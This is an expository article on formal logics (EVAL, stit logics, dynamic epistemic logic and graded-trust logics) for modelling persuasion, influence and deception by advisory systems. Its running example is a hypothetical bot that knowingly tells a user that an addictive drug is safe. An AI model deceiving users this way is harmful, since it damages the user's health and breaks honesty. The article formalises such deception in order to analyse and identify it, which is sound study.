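# Formal logics of persuasion and deception by multi-agent advisory systems

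## The case to be modelled and the logical tools it needs

Formal logics of persuasion and deception are symbolic languages for describing what agents know, believe and choose. Such a description can be used to derive whether an agent changed someone's beliefs, steered their actions or misled them. The field draws on epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, whose modern form goes back to Georg Henrik von Wright's work in 1951 and Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). It also draws on logics of action, which philosophers and computer scientists developed to describe what an agent's choices bring about. One application is the advisory system, which may be a single chatbot or a mix of programs and people. It can affect a user's decision by telling the user something or by changing what the user can do.

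*Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues, 2021) presents a small case of this kind. John has back pain and browses websites that give medical advice and sell drugs. A bot messages him about a fairly priced drug, claiming that it is an excellent remedy that will take away all his pain and that he can use it for as long as he likes without becoming dependent. John buys the drug and starts taking it, but the bot knows that it is addictive and that the addiction seriously harms health. John's wife Ann then finds out that the pills are dangerous and removes them all from the closet, and John stops taking the drug.

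The bot influenced John by changing his beliefs, while Ann influenced him by removing one of his options without changing his beliefs. Bonnet and colleagues call this removal of an option regimentation. In such a system, the bot is the persuader, Ann is the restrictor, and John, who receives the advice and then chooses, is the user.

The modeller has to specify what each agent can do, knows and wants, and derive from this who influenced whom and whether the advice was deceptive. A record of events is not enough. Suppose a second bot sends John the same message but has no information that points to addiction, and John again reads it and takes the pills. The two logs are identical, but only the first bot deceived him, because it knew better. The difference depends on which states of affairs the bot's information ruled out and how events could have gone had it kept silent, so a model has to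 contain these alternatives as well as the actual events.

The word "knows" needs some care when applied to a bot. Bonnet and colleagues mainly have artificial agents in mind, and they use "persuader" and "mental state" as convenient shortcuts. Their logic, EVAL (Epistemic Volitional Action Logic), defines knowledge as a structural property of an agent's information and applies the same definition to programs and people.

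### Possible worlds, knowledge and belief

A possible world is one complete way things could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) introduces the idea with Zoe, who can hear her yard but cannot see it. The yard may or may not contain a hen, and may or may not contain a dog, which makes four worlds. The hen clucks all the time and the dog never barks. Suppose there is a hen and no dog. Zoe can rule out the two worlds without a hen, but she cannot tell which of the other two she is in. She knows that there is a hen because every world she cannot rule out has one, but she does not know whether there is a dog because only one of those worlds has one.

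The general definition is no more than this:

K_i φ is true at a world w if and only if φ is true at every world that agent i cannot tell apart from w.

The worlds that an agent cannot distinguish from w form its information set at w. Since w is indistinguishable from itself, it always belongs to the set, so whatever the agent knows at w is true there. This standard of knowledge is strict, because it requires information that rules out every possibility of error.

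Belief is weaker. In EVAL some worlds of an information set count as plausible for the agent, and the agent believes whatever is true in all of the plausible ones:

B_i φ = K_i (plausible_i → φ)

An agent may find the actual world implausible, and then its beliefs can be false.

John's case fits into eight worlds. To keep things small, suppose that the pills are already in the house, that Ann does nothing, and that John acts only after the bot has acted. (The drawing is an illustration and does not come from Bonnet and colleagues.)

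| | Bot recommends, John takes | Bot recommends, John abstains | Bot silent, John takes | Bot silent, John abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug is addictive | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Drug is harmless | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

World 1 is the actual one. The bot can tell the rows apart, so its information set consists of worlds 1 to 4 and it knows that the drug is addictive. John cannot, and his information set contains all eight worlds. Suppose he trusts the website, so that only worlds 1 and 2, where the site recommends an addictive drug, are implausible to him. Before any message arrives, John does not believe that the drug is harmless, because worlds 3 and 4 are still plausible to him. He does believe that if the bot recommends the drug, it is harmless, and the message will turn this conditional belief into an unconditional one. He does not know the conditional, because it is false in worlds 1 and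 2, which his information does not exclude.

### Histories and moments

Each row of the drawing represents a moment, which is the set of histories still open at a point in time. A history is one complete course of events, and each world in a row has its own. The four worlds in the top row share everything up to now, including the pills in the closet and what those pills do to people, and differ only in what comes next.

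Logicians usually draw the same thing as a tree. The trunk forks where the bot recommends the drug or keeps silent, and each branch forks again where John takes the pills or leaves them. A history is a path from the root to the tip of a branch, and a moment is a point that several paths run through. The bottom row is another tree of the same shape, in which the drug is harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025) traces the picture to a letter that Saul Kripke wrote to the logician Arthur Prior in 1958. Such trees fork only towards the future, and possibilities are lost as time passes. Once John has read the message, he can no longer avoid having read it, but he can still throw the pills away.

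EVAL takes worlds as basic and defines moments as classes of worlds that are alternatives to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* calls structures of this type Ockhamist frames. Taking moments and histories as basic instead would make little difference. Lorini and Sartor (2014), in *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence*, a forerunner of EVAL, show that every world in their version corresponds to exactly one moment-history pair, so either description can be translated into the other.

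Moments and information sets are both sets of worlds, but a moment contains the worlds that the agents' actions can still decide between, while an information set contains the worlds that an agent cannot rule out. In the top row, no action by any agent can make the drug harmless, but John does not know that.

### Necessity, "next" and "after this joint action"

EVAL has three operators for moving about in such a model.

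The formula □φ means that φ is true in all histories passing through the current moment, or that φ is "settled". The formula ◇φ means that φ is true in at least one of those histories. At world 1 it is settled that the drug is addictive, and it is possible that the bot stays silent.

Xφ, read "next, φ", means that φ is true one step further along the actual history. At world 1, it is true that John will next have the message in front of him. The stronger claim with □ in front, that this is settled and cannot fail to happen, is false because the bot could have kept quiet.

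[δ]φ reads "if the agents perform the joint action δ, φ will be true afterwards". A joint action assigns one action to each agent. For instance, the bot makes a suggestion while John and Ann do nothing. Doing nothing counts as an action, called *skip*. The operator follows the actual history, so the formula is true by default when the agents are about to do something other than δ. EVAL uses this operator to define "next", written Xφ, which holds when some joint action is about to take place and φ is true after it.

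The "after" operator comes from a tradition that names actions. *Action theories* (Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, 2018) sorts logics of action by whether they mention only the result ("I bring it about that the computer is on") or also the means ("by pushing the power button"). EVAL has both, and modelling an advisory system requires both, because getting John to swallow a pill by recommending it is a different kind of act from doing so by hiding every other painkiller in the house.

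To evaluate [δ]φ, one first discards every world in which δ is not what happens next and removes δ from the front of the remaining histories. Moments and information sets then contain only the remaining worlds. Next, one updates the facts. For each action and fact, the modeller has specified a condition under which the action makes the fact true and another under which it makes the fact false. John's taking the drug makes "John has ingested the drug" true if he has the drug. Ann's hiding the pills makes "John has the drug" false unconditionally. If two agents act at the same time and one action would make a fact true while the other would make it false, the fact keeps its previous truth value.

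When information sets shrink, every agent's set keeps only worlds in which δ took place. This is a strong assumption, because it means that after each step every agent knows exactly what every other agent did. For example, Ann learns of the bot's message as soon as John does. The assumption is harmless in a story with three characters, but a real chatbot talks to its user in private, and modelling private messages would require a different update rule.

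### Two ways of seeing to it that

The "sees to it that" operators, or stit operators, connect a result with an agent, which none of the operators so far does. They come from a family of logics due to Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff, which treat a choice as a set of histories. The bot narrows the open histories to those of worlds 1 and 2 when it recommends the drug at world 1, and would have narrowed them to those of worlds 3 and 4 by keeping silent. An agent sees to it that φ when φ holds in every history in the set it has chosen, whatever the other agents do.

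The Chellas operator, named after the philosopher Brian Chellas, expresses just this guarantee. For a single agent i who is performing action a, it comes to

[i cstit]φ = choose(a) ∧ □(choose(a) → φ)

In words, i does a, and φ is true in every open history in which i does a. Someone who eats the last slice of a cake sees to it, in the Chellas sense, that the cake is gone. She also sees to it that the sun rises tomorrow, because the sun rises in every history open to her. Herzig and colleagues state the principle that every agent sees to whatever is settled. This includes logical truths.

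The deliberative operator removes these unwanted cases with one more clause:

[i dstit]φ = [i cstit]φ ∧ ¬□φ

The result must also not have been inevitable. The cake-eater deliberately sees to it that the cake is gone, but not that the sun rises. Lorini and Sartor defend this condition on causal grounds. They argue that a result is the consequence of an action only if the action suffices for it and the result might not have occurred without the action. The condition is fairly weak, since it requires only one open history without φ, and the agent need not have had any choice that would have ruled φ out.

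At world 1 the bot deliberately sees to it that John will next have the message. It sees to it that John has pills in the closet only in the Chellas sense, since he has them whatever the bot does. It does not see to it in either sense that John takes the drug, because world 2 lies within the same choice, and there John reads the message but does not take the pills.

This seems to conflict with the story, in which the bot got John to take the drug. The problem is general, because Lorini and Sartor prove that no agent can see to it that another agent will next deliberately see to something. If Ann could guarantee that John will deliberately take a walk, the walk would be inevitable by the time John came to choose, so he would not be taking it deliberately. They therefore use a weaker notion, in which one agent influences another by seeing to it that every *rational* choice of the other leads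 to the result. In their example, two people sit at a table with an apple, a banana and a pear, and one of them likes apples best, then bananas, then pears. If the other eats the apple, the banana and the pear both remain available, but only the banana is a rational choice. Taking the apple therefore influences the neighbour to eat the banana, though the neighbour still chooses freely. To apply this notion to John, the model must include what he wants as well as what he believes.

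### Knowledge before and after the choice

Deception also depends on what the deceiver knows while choosing, and a single notion of knowledge is not enough to capture this. The operator K in EVAL stands for ex ante knowledge, which an agent has independently of its current choice. For every action an agent can choose, its information set contains at least one world in which it chooses that action. The bot therefore cannot know ex ante that it will recommend the drug if it can also stay silent.

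Ex post knowledge is what the agent knows given the choice it has made:

Kpost_i φ = for every action a of i: choose(a) → K_i (choose(a) → φ)

One removes from the agent's information set the worlds in which the agent acts differently from how it actually acts, then checks whether φ holds in all the rest. For the bot at world 1, this removes worlds 3 and 4. The bot then knows that John will have the message, which it did not know ex ante. It still does not know whether he will take the drug, because worlds 1 and 2 both remain.

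We need the concept of ex ante knowledge to explain how an agent chooses. A rational agent compares the outcomes of recommending and staying silent, which it can do only while its information set includes both worlds where it recommends and worlds where it stays silent. Ex post, only one of these kinds remains in the set.

Without ex post knowledge, no agent could ever knowingly do anything that it could have avoided. Bonnet and colleagues do not spell this out, but it follows from their definitions in a few lines:

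1. An agent's information set is the same at every world of a moment, and at each of those worlds it contains that world. So whatever the agent knows ex ante is true throughout the moment: K_i φ → □φ.
2. Suppose that the bot knows ex ante that it deliberately sees to it that φ. By step 1, it is settled that the bot does so.
3. What an agent sees to is true, so φ is settled as well.
4. But the deliberative operator includes the clause that φ is not settled, which is a contradiction.

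The formula K_i [i dstit]φ is therefore false in every model, for every φ, so a theory of deception with only ex ante knowledge would count no one as a deceiver. The corresponding formula with ex post knowledge is satisfiable. For example, Kpost_Bot [Bot dstit] X(John has the message) is true at world 1.

The stages also matter for blame. *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) illustrates this with an example from a *Mission: Impossible* film. Ethan is to activate the fail-safe mechanisms of two bombs, L and B. Luther and Benji must then each cut a wire at the same instant, without being able to communicate, and the right wire depends on what Ethan managed to do. Ethan reaches only the detonator of bomb B. In one version, neither Luther nor Benji knows this. Both cut the red wire, which has the better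 odds, and Luther's bomb, L, explodes. In the other version, Luther is secretly working for the terrorists and has found out what Ethan did, and he cuts the same red wire. His movement and its effect are the same in both versions, but only the traitor knows, once he has chosen, that bomb L will explode.

The names for the stages of knowledge differ across the literature. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen follow game theory in distinguishing three stages. Ex ante knowledge precedes the choice, ex interim knowledge includes the agent's own choice but not yet the choices of others, and ex post knowledge comes after everyone's choice has taken effect. Bonnet and colleagues use "ex post" for what is usually called ex interim. EVAL has no separate operator for the last stage, so one performs a joint action and checks what the agents know afterwards. That stage is also simpler in EVAL than in the film,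 because EVAL agents see everything that was done, whereas Benji does not learn from the explosion that Luther caused it.

The names reflect a disagreement about whether agents always know which action they have chosen. In EVAL they do. If the bot suggests the drug, then Kpost_Bot choose(suggest) holds trivially, because the definition excludes every world in which the bot does anything else. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen object to the same feature in an earlier logic by Emiliano Lorini and co-authors. In their counterexample, Ethan activates one of the two mechanisms but cannot tell the detonators apart. He should be able to plead that he did not know which one he was activating, but he cannot do so in a logic that makes knowledge of one's own action automatic. The objection also applies to EVAL. A modeller can soften it by choosing coarser action names, such as "activate a mechanism" instead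 of "activate the mechanism of L", so that the agent is uncertain about the action's effect rather than the action itself. Whether this is natural will depend on the system.

### The parts of an EVAL model

An EVAL model has seven parts.

| Part | What it is | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds | A non-empty set of complete alternatives | Everything else attaches to them |
| Histories | For each world, an infinite sequence of joint actions | What each agent does now and later |
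| Moments | Classes of worlds that are alternatives to one another | What is settled and what is open; which actions are available |
| Information sets | For each agent, a division of the worlds into groups it cannot tell apart | Knowledge |
| Plausibility | For each world and agent, a mark of 1 or 0 | Belief, including false belief |
| Utility | For each world and agent, a value of 1, 0 or −1 | Which choices are rational; whether advice harms the user |
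| Facts | For each world, the atomic statements true there | Pills, pain, addiction |

Bonnet and colleagues model John's story with three agents and four actions: take, suggest, hide and skip. The facts are whether John has the drug, has ingested it, is addicted and is in pain. They express what the agents know about all this in nine premises, from which the verdicts are to follow.

The models must satisfy several constraints. Agents know which actions are available to them, now and after any sequence of joint actions. This is a stronger requirement than it may seem, because it excludes a case in which John has forgotten that he still has a painkiller at the back of a drawer. An agent's information set must also cover all of the agent's own options, both now and after any sequence of joint actions. Every agent finds at least one world plausible, so no agent believes a contradiction. Finally,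 the assumption of independent choices states that agents can choose together any combination of actions that they could choose individually.

Utility is the coarsest part. It attaches to whole histories, has only three values, and is not changed by actions. Bonnet and colleagues explain the values by giving each agent one thing it likes and one thing it dislikes. A history is good for the agent if it gets what it likes and avoids what it dislikes, bad if the reverse happens, and neutral otherwise. If John likes being free of pain and dislikes being addicted, taking a harmless drug that works is good for him, and not taking it is neutral because he remains in pain but does not become addicted. Taking an addictive drug that works is also neutral, since it relieves his pain but leaves him addicted, which is an odd result for the case the paper is about. The formal definition does not require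 this rule, however. The utility function may assign any of the three values to any world, and one of the nine premises departs from the rule by making a history bad for John exactly when he is addicted.

Deriving verdicts also requires rules of proof. Bonnet and colleagues give three groups of axioms: principles for the special atomic statements about actions, plausibility and utility; the standard principles for knowledge and necessity; and "reduction axioms", which rewrite any formula containing an "after" operator, step by step, into one without it. For instance, one can find out what John knows after a joint action by asking what he knows now about the worlds in which that action takes place. They state, without printing a proof, that the resulting system is sound and complete, meaning that a formula is provable exactly when it is true at every world of every model. A modeller can therefore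 establish that a system's advice is deceptive by deriving that verdict from the premises. Showing that the premises do not support the verdict takes only one model in which they are true and the verdict is false, and such a model can be as small as the table of eight worlds.

How hard this is for a computer is partly an open question. Bonnet and colleagues conjecture that checking whether an EVAL formula is satisfiable is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. They outline how to prove this by translating EVAL into a fragment of propositional dynamic logic, but leave the proof to future work. EVAL contains the standard logic of knowledge for several agents, whose satisfiability problem is already PSPACE-hard, so checking satisfiability in EVAL is at least as hard.

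## Representing the agent that persuades

The bot changes what John believes about the drug, and the model needs a formula that is true exactly when it does so knowingly. Bonnet and colleagues define persuasion as follows:

Persuades(i, j, φ) = Kpost_i [i dstit] X B_j φ

In words, agent i knows, given its choice, that it deliberately sees to it that agent j will next believe φ. John's eight worlds are enough to test each part of this condition. The drug is addictive in worlds 1 to 4, and the bot recommends it in worlds 1, 2, 5 and 6.

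The innermost part, B_j φ, stands for belief, not knowledge, so the definition covers both true and false claims. The "next" operator X places the belief one step after the persuader's choice. If John comes to believe a claim only after the last of ten messages, only that message counts as persuading him, even if it would have failed without the other nine.

The "deliberately sees to it" operator requires that the bot's choice guarantee the belief and that the belief was not inevitable. Both conditions hold at world 1 because John will believe that the drug is harmless whether world 1 or world 2 comes about, and he would not have believed it had the bot kept silent.

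The outermost operator, Kpost, rules out accidental persuasion by requiring the bot to know, once it has chosen to recommend the drug, how its message will affect John. This requirement is demanding. If nine users in ten trust the bot but it cannot tell which kind of user it is talking to, it persuades nobody in this sense, because for all it knows, the current user will not believe the message.

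The definition does not require the persuader to mislead. At world 5, the bot knows that the drug is harmless and still persuades John. A bot with no information about addiction also persuades him if it knows how he will take the message. Deception requires a further condition on the persuader's own beliefs.

Bonnet and colleagues intend the definition to cover maintaining a belief as well as creating one, but it covers maintenance only in a narrow range of cases, which they do not discuss. The "not inevitable" clause requires an open history in which John lacks the belief at the next moment. Under EVAL's rule for updating beliefs, he can lose a belief about a fixed fact, such as whether the drug is addictive, only if something happens that he had found wholly implausible. A daily reassuring message therefore maintains his belief if he was certain that it would come, since its absence would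 then have shaken his belief. If he half expected silence, his belief would have survived without the message, so the bot did not maintain it under the definition. Real reassurance often counteracts the gradual fading of a belief, which EVAL does not model.

### How a message changes beliefs

EVAL treats a recommendation as an action like any other. It changes no facts about pills or pain, and the logic does not attach a content to it. The agents simply observe that it happened, and their beliefs change in three steps:

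1. Delete the worlds in which the bot does not recommend the drug, as after any joint action. This leaves John with worlds 1, 2, 5 and 6.
2. Keep the plausibility marks of the worlds that remain. Worlds 1 and 2 were implausible to John and still are, so his plausible worlds are now 5 and 6. The drug is harmless in both, and he believes that it is harmless.
3. If none of the agent's plausible worlds has survived, mark all the worlds left in its information set as plausible.

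The update deletes the worlds that contradict the action John observed but keeps those that contradict the bot's claim, including world 1, the actual world.

The third step can remove more beliefs than the message contradicts. Suppose John had been sure that the site would keep silent, so that worlds 1, 2, 5 and 6 were all implausible to him. The message then removes every world he found plausible. After the reset he finds all four remaining worlds plausible and believes only what he knows. He also loses beliefs unrelated to the site, such as that Ann is at work, unless he strictly knew them. Bonnet and colleagues call this a drastic revision and use it because it guarantees that no agent ends up with contradictory beliefs.

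### Trust as a prior belief

Since the message carries no content, its effect on John depends entirely on which worlds he found plausible beforehand. His trust in the bot is a conditional belief he already held, "if the bot recommends the drug, it is harmless", which the modeller has to add to the model.

The result depends on which worlds John finds plausible. If he finds all eight plausible, the same recommendation leaves him undecided between worlds 1 and 2 and worlds 5 and 6, so the bot has not persuaded him of anything about addiction. If he instead finds worlds 5 and 6 implausible, because he thinks the site promotes only addictive drugs, the recommendation convinces him that the drug is addictive.

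Bonnet and colleagues represent trust with two of their nine premises. In these, John believes that if the bot makes its suggestion, taking the drug will remove his pain without making him addicted, and the bot knows that he believes this. They therefore derive persuasion from trust, but do not explain how John came to trust a website or address whether he should have.

Because the conditional belief in this treatment specifies both the speaker and the subject, John can trust Ann's recommendation but not the bot's, and he can trust the bot on side effects but not on prices. The drawback is that the modeller must write a separate conditional for each message and each claim.

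### Optimistic and pessimistic users

EVAL uses two definitions of rationality to connect beliefs with choices, since a belief alone does not lead anyone to take a pill. Both definitions compare the outcomes that the agent finds plausible.

An *optimistically* rational agent chooses an action whose best plausible outcome is at least as good as that of any other available action. A *pessimistically* rational agent compares the worst plausible outcomes instead. Decision theorists call these rules maximax and maximin. Neither uses probabilities, so a single plausible world can determine the choice, however unlikely it is.

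Let taking a harmless pill be good for John, taking an addictive one bad, and abstaining neutral. If John trusts the bot as before, his options look like this:

| | Taking the drug: best / worst plausible outcome | Abstaining | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the recommendation | good / good | neutral | takes it | takes it |
| After silence | good / bad | neutral | takes it | abstains |

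The recommendation makes a difference only if John is a pessimist. An optimistic John takes the pills even if the bot keeps silent, because he finds it plausible that they are harmless and doesn't consider other possibilities, so reassurance about safety doesn't change his choice. To change it, the bot must instead claim that the drug is an excellent remedy, and John must previously have seen no prospect of relief.

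Bonnet and colleagues assume that John is an optimist. In a model of a real adviser, this assumption needs as much care as the one about trust, because the same message to the same trusting user may or may not influence the choice, depending on whether it holds.

### From persuasion to influence

Influence has the same outer operators as persuasion, with a choice where the belief was:

Influences(i, j, φ) = Kpost_i [i dstit] X (Rat_j → [j cstit]φ)

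Here Rat_j means that j is rational, in either the optimistic or the pessimistic sense. The persuader knowingly and deliberately sees to it that the user, if rational, will see to it that φ.

The main result that connects the two notions is Proposition 3 of Bonnet and colleagues, which concerns optimists. Suppose i persuades j of the following claim, where a is one of j's options:

"It is plausible to j that j does a and that this is good for j; and if j does anything else, it is not good for j."

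Suppose also that i knows that j will next be optimistically rational and able to do a. Then, according to the proposition, i influences j to do a. Most of the proof is short:

1. By the definition of persuasion, j next believes the claim in every open history in which i makes the same choice.
2. In EVAL, agents are never wrong about their own beliefs. So j does find some world plausible in which j does a with a good result, and finds no world plausible in which another option has a good result.
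3. The best plausible outcome of a is therefore good, and the best plausible outcome of any other option is at most neutral. For an optimist, a is the only rational choice.
4. So in each of these histories j does a if j is rational. Whoever does a trivially sees to it that a is done.
5. Since i knows, given its choice, that it is persuading j, it also knows everything that follows from this.

These steps establish every part of influence except the "not inevitable" clause, which the published proof sketch does not address. A model with two worlds shows that this clause does not follow from the premises. Suppose that in both worlds John is about to take the pill and has no other option. In the first world, the bot sends him a recommendation with a discount code, which makes taking the pill good for him. In the second, it sends nothing, and taking the pill is neutral. John and the bot know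 all this, except that neither knows ex ante what the bot will choose. In the first world, the bot persuades John that taking the pill is his only good option, and he will be rational and able to take it, so every premise is true. Yet the bot does not influence his choice, because he would have taken the pill without the message.

The proposition holds if we add the missing premise that i knows j could otherwise have rationally chosen something else. The premise about j's rationality then becomes unnecessary, because influence already concerns only what j does *if* rational. That premise is better dropped, because ex ante knowledge covers all open histories. If i knows ex ante that j will be rational, no irrational choice is open to j, so once persuasion has left a as the only rational choice, j has no alternative to a.

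The wording of the claim also matters, because the proof sketch replaces its first half with the conditional "if j does a, it is good for j". A user who is certain of not taking the pill believes this conditional trivially, since they take the pill in none of the worlds they consider plausible. They may still rationally abstain if abstaining is neutral. The wording in the proposition itself avoids this problem.

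Bonnet and colleagues add that a similar result holds for pessimists, given the same additional premise. The persuader has to convince a pessimistic user that option a has no bad consequences while every other option might have some.

### Lies as updates, and three kinds of hearer

Dynamic epistemic logic, the logic of how information changes knowledge and belief, offers another way to represent the persuader, by making the claim part of the action. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) treats "a lies to b that φ" as an operation on models. Agent a can lie that φ only if a believes φ is false, and the lie normally makes b believe φ while leaving a's own belief unchanged.

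The technique is easiest to picture with arrows, where an arrow for John from world w to world v means that at w he considers v possible. At w, he believes whatever is true in every world his arrows from w reach. In the simplest case, the speaker is outside the model and knows all the facts. A lie that the drug is harmless removes all of John's arrows to worlds where it is addictive but leaves those worlds in place. Deleting them would also delete the actual world, because the lie is false there, as van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues point out in *On the Logic of Lying*.

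A single axiom gives the result:

[lie that φ] B_i ψ ↔ (¬φ → B_i [truthful announcement that φ] ψ)

If φ is false, the hearer believes ψ after the lie that φ exactly when he believed beforehand that ψ would hold after a truthful announcement of φ. He mistakes the lie for a truthful announcement and draws the same conclusions from it.

When the speaker is an agent in the model, her lie should change the hearer's beliefs without convincing her too. If Ann's lie that φ were represented as an outsider's false announcement that Ann believes φ, it would change Ann's beliefs along with everyone else's, and she would believe her own lie. Van Ditmarsch therefore leaves the speaker's arrows unchanged and removes only the hearer's arrows to worlds where the speaker does not believe φ. The same operation also represents a truthful speaker and a bluffer, who asserts φ without believing it or its negation.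 The hearer reacts the same way in all three cases, and only the speaker's prior belief differs.

The hearer's own prior beliefs can get in the way. Suppose John already believes that the drug is addictive when he reads that it is harmless. Van Ditmarsch distinguishes three kinds of hearer, and EVAL's rule adds another possibility:

| Hearer | What John believes afterwards |
|---|---|
| Credulous: accepts everything | Everything, including contradictions |
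| Sceptical: accepts only what fits his beliefs | The drug is addictive |
| Belief-revising: accepts the claim and gives up what conflicts with it | The drug is harmless |
| EVAL, with trust in the site | Neither that it is addictive nor that it is harmless |

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove that a credulous hearer ends up with contradictory beliefs if and only if he believed the opposite of the claim beforehand. The result in the last row follows from the reset. If John believes that the drug is addictive and that the site recommends only harmless drugs, he does not expect the site to recommend it. A recommendation rules out all his plausible worlds. He then loses his old belief about the drug without gaining the new one, and he stops trusting the site. If he did not trust the site beforehand, EVAL makes him behave like the sceptic.

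A sceptic may learn something from a failed lie. Van Ditmarsch illustrates this with a riddle in which Anne and Bill each hold a natural number, zero included, and know that the two numbers are consecutive. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne falsely announces that she knows Bill's number, which could be true only if she had 0. Bill knows that she has 2 or 4, so he does not believe her. If she had 4, she would have known that he would not believe her, so her attempt gives him a reason to think that she has 2.

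Belief revision needs more structure than EVAL's two grades of plausibility. In Van Ditmarsch's version, the hearer ranks worlds from most to least plausible. The hearer also ranks what the speaker may be doing, with telling the truth first, bluffing second and lying last. After a surprising message, the hearer turns to the most plausible of the remaining worlds, whereas an EVAL agent starts again from what it knows.

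These logics have two advantages for modelling chatbots. They apply to any claim, including claims about what other people believe, without a separate conditional for each. They can also represent messages that only some agents receive, which EVAL's update cannot. However, they lack explicit agency, as van Ditmarsch acknowledges, and agency is essential to persuasion as Bonnet and colleagues understand it. The logic does not distinguish an agent's announcement from an outsider's report of that agent's belief. It describes the effect of a lie on John, but it has no operator to express whether the bot brought this about and could have avoided it.

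Trust is also harder to express in these logics, because a credulous hearer is credulous towards everyone. *Extending Dynamic Epistemic Logic to Express Misinformation* (Chow, 2020) lists trust among the things the standard logic leaves out. Chow's own systems deal mainly with hearers who notice that a message conflicts with what they already hold. Such a hearer may ignore the message or accept its negation, which Chow proves are equivalent policies in two-valued logic.

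### Graded belief and graded trust

So far, John has either believed a claim or not. But a persuader may achieve a good deal without producing full belief. Katarzyna Budzyńska and Magdalena Kacprzak developed a logic called AGn to describe this. Its basic operator counts how many worlds the agent considers possible and in how many of those the claim is true, for example one out of four. One can then follow this ratio through a dialogue, message by message.

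Budzyńska and Kacprzak (2010), in *Changing Probabilistic Beliefs in Persuasion*, replace counting with probabilities, which they take from a logic by Barteld Kooi. In Kooi's logic an announcement has the same effect whoever makes it, and the hearer must believe it unless he gave it probability zero. They therefore add a trust function, which assigns 0, ½ or 1 to each pair of agents. The hearer accepts the speaker's claim if trust is 1, ignores it if trust is ½, and accepts the opposite if trust is 0.

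In one example, a safe opens only with the right pair of keys from a set numbered 1 to 5. The persuader has keys 1, 2 and 4, and the user has keys 3 and 5. Only the persuader knows that the user's keys are the right pair. She wants to trade key 2 for key 3, so she falsely claims that the safe needs one odd and one even key. There are ten possible pairs, so the user initially assigns a probability of 1/10 to holding the right one.

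| User's trust in the persuader | Before | After her claim | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (believes her) | 1/10 | 0 | 1/6 |
| ½ (ignores her) | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| 0 (believes the opposite) | 1/10 | 1/4 | 0 |

The trusting user gives away a key to the safe and thinks his chances have improved. The three attitudes correspond to the three ways of marking John's worlds in EVAL, but probabilities also show how much each step of the dialogue achieved.

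A trust level of 1 makes the user certain, and in Kooi's logic certainty is permanent. If the persuader later retracted her claim, the user would ignore the correction because he now assigns it probability zero. Budzyńska and Kacprzak propose letting excluded worlds return, but concede that in general it is hard to determine which worlds and with what probabilities. Their rule also produces a single updated model for each announcement, which works for one hearer, but several hearers who trust the persuader to different degrees would each need their own update.

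Lorini, Jiang and Perrussel, in *Trust-based belief change* (2014), avoid the second difficulty. In their logic, each hearer trusts each speaker on each claim to some degree and revises its beliefs accordingly. For example, Bill wonders whether a stock will rise. On a scale from 0 to 5, he trusts the broker Mary's judgement with strength 3 and the broker Jack's with strength 1. If both tell him it will rise, he believes it with strength 4, the sum of the two.

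If the brokers disagree, the result depends on the rule for combining their statements. Suppose Bill trusts each broker as much on "it will rise" as on "it will not". Mary tells him that it will not rise, and then Jack tells him that it will. Under the additive rule, Bill believes the last trusted speaker, so he believes Jack with strength 1. Under a compensatory rule, which balances the sources, he continues to believe Mary with strength 2. The modeller's choice of rule can thus determine which of several advisers persuades the user.

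Graded models also have some software support. *Model checking of persuasion in multi-agent systems* describes Perseus, a program that checks whether AGn formulas are true in a given model and searches for values that make them true. Budzyńska, Kacprzak and Rembelski (2010) extended Perseus to probabilistic beliefs and trust. Bonnet and colleagues present no such tool for EVAL.

These graded logics require more input from the modeller, who may find it much harder to defend the number 3 on a scale of 5 than the statement "John trusts the site about side effects". Neither logic has a "sees to it" operator, so neither can express what the bot could have avoided. Bonnet and colleagues name graded belief as a planned extension of EVAL. The definition of persuasion would then have to change, because "the user will next believe φ" would need to specify how strongly the user believes φ, and someone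 would have to decide how large a change counts as persuasion.

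## Representing the agent that restricts the user's options

Ann does not argue with John about the drug. She changes what he can do, so her part of the model has to show which options John has at each moment and which of them he would choose if he were rational. The smallest case of this kind is the table with an apple, a banana and a pear that Lorini and Sartor use. One person eats a fruit. Then her neighbour, who ranks apples above bananas and bananas above pears, eats one of the other two. There are six histories, and the neighbour can face three different choices:

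| First person eats | Neighbour can eat | Neighbour's rational choice |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Banana or pear | Banana |
| Banana | Apple or pear | Apple |
| Pear | Apple or banana | Apple |

Once the apple is gone, two histories remain. In one of them the neighbour eats the pear, which is possible but not rational.

Lorini and Sartor mark some choices as rational and require that every agent always has at least one, but they leave the link between rational choices and preferences to later work. EVAL supplies this link by computing rational choices from beliefs and utilities. EVAL's scale has three grades, which is enough to rate the apple good, the banana neutral and the pear bad, but a fourth fruit would have to share a grade with one of these.

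The restrictor can also regiment by adding options, and the coarse scale matters more in this case. Ann might leave the pills where they are and put a better painkiller next to them. If John is an optimist and still finds it plausible that taking the pills will turn out well, taking them remains a rational choice, because the scale has no value above "good". Ann can then influence John by removing an option but not by adding one.

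### Why no agent can make another act deliberately

Influence has to be limited to rational choices because, as Lorini and Sartor prove, no agent can see to it that another will deliberately see to anything. For example, Ann's present choice cannot guarantee that John will next deliberately see to it that φ.

1. John then deliberately sees to it that φ in every history that is compatible with Ann's present choice.
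2. Consider the next moment. The histories that run through it have not yet separated while Ann is choosing, and no agent can choose between histories that separate only later. So all of them are compatible with Ann's choice.
3. It follows that John deliberately sees to it that φ in every history through that next moment.
4. Whatever an agent sees to is true. So φ is true in all these histories, which means that φ is settled.
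5. But John sees to φ deliberately only if φ is false in at least one history through that moment. This is a contradiction.

The proof also works in EVAL, because the worlds of the next moment all share the joint action that has just taken place, including Ann's part in it, as step 2 requires.

The operator that Lorini and Sartor propose in 2014 avoids the contradiction by adding a condition about rationality:

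[i infl j]φ = [i cstit] X (Rat_j → [j dstit]φ)

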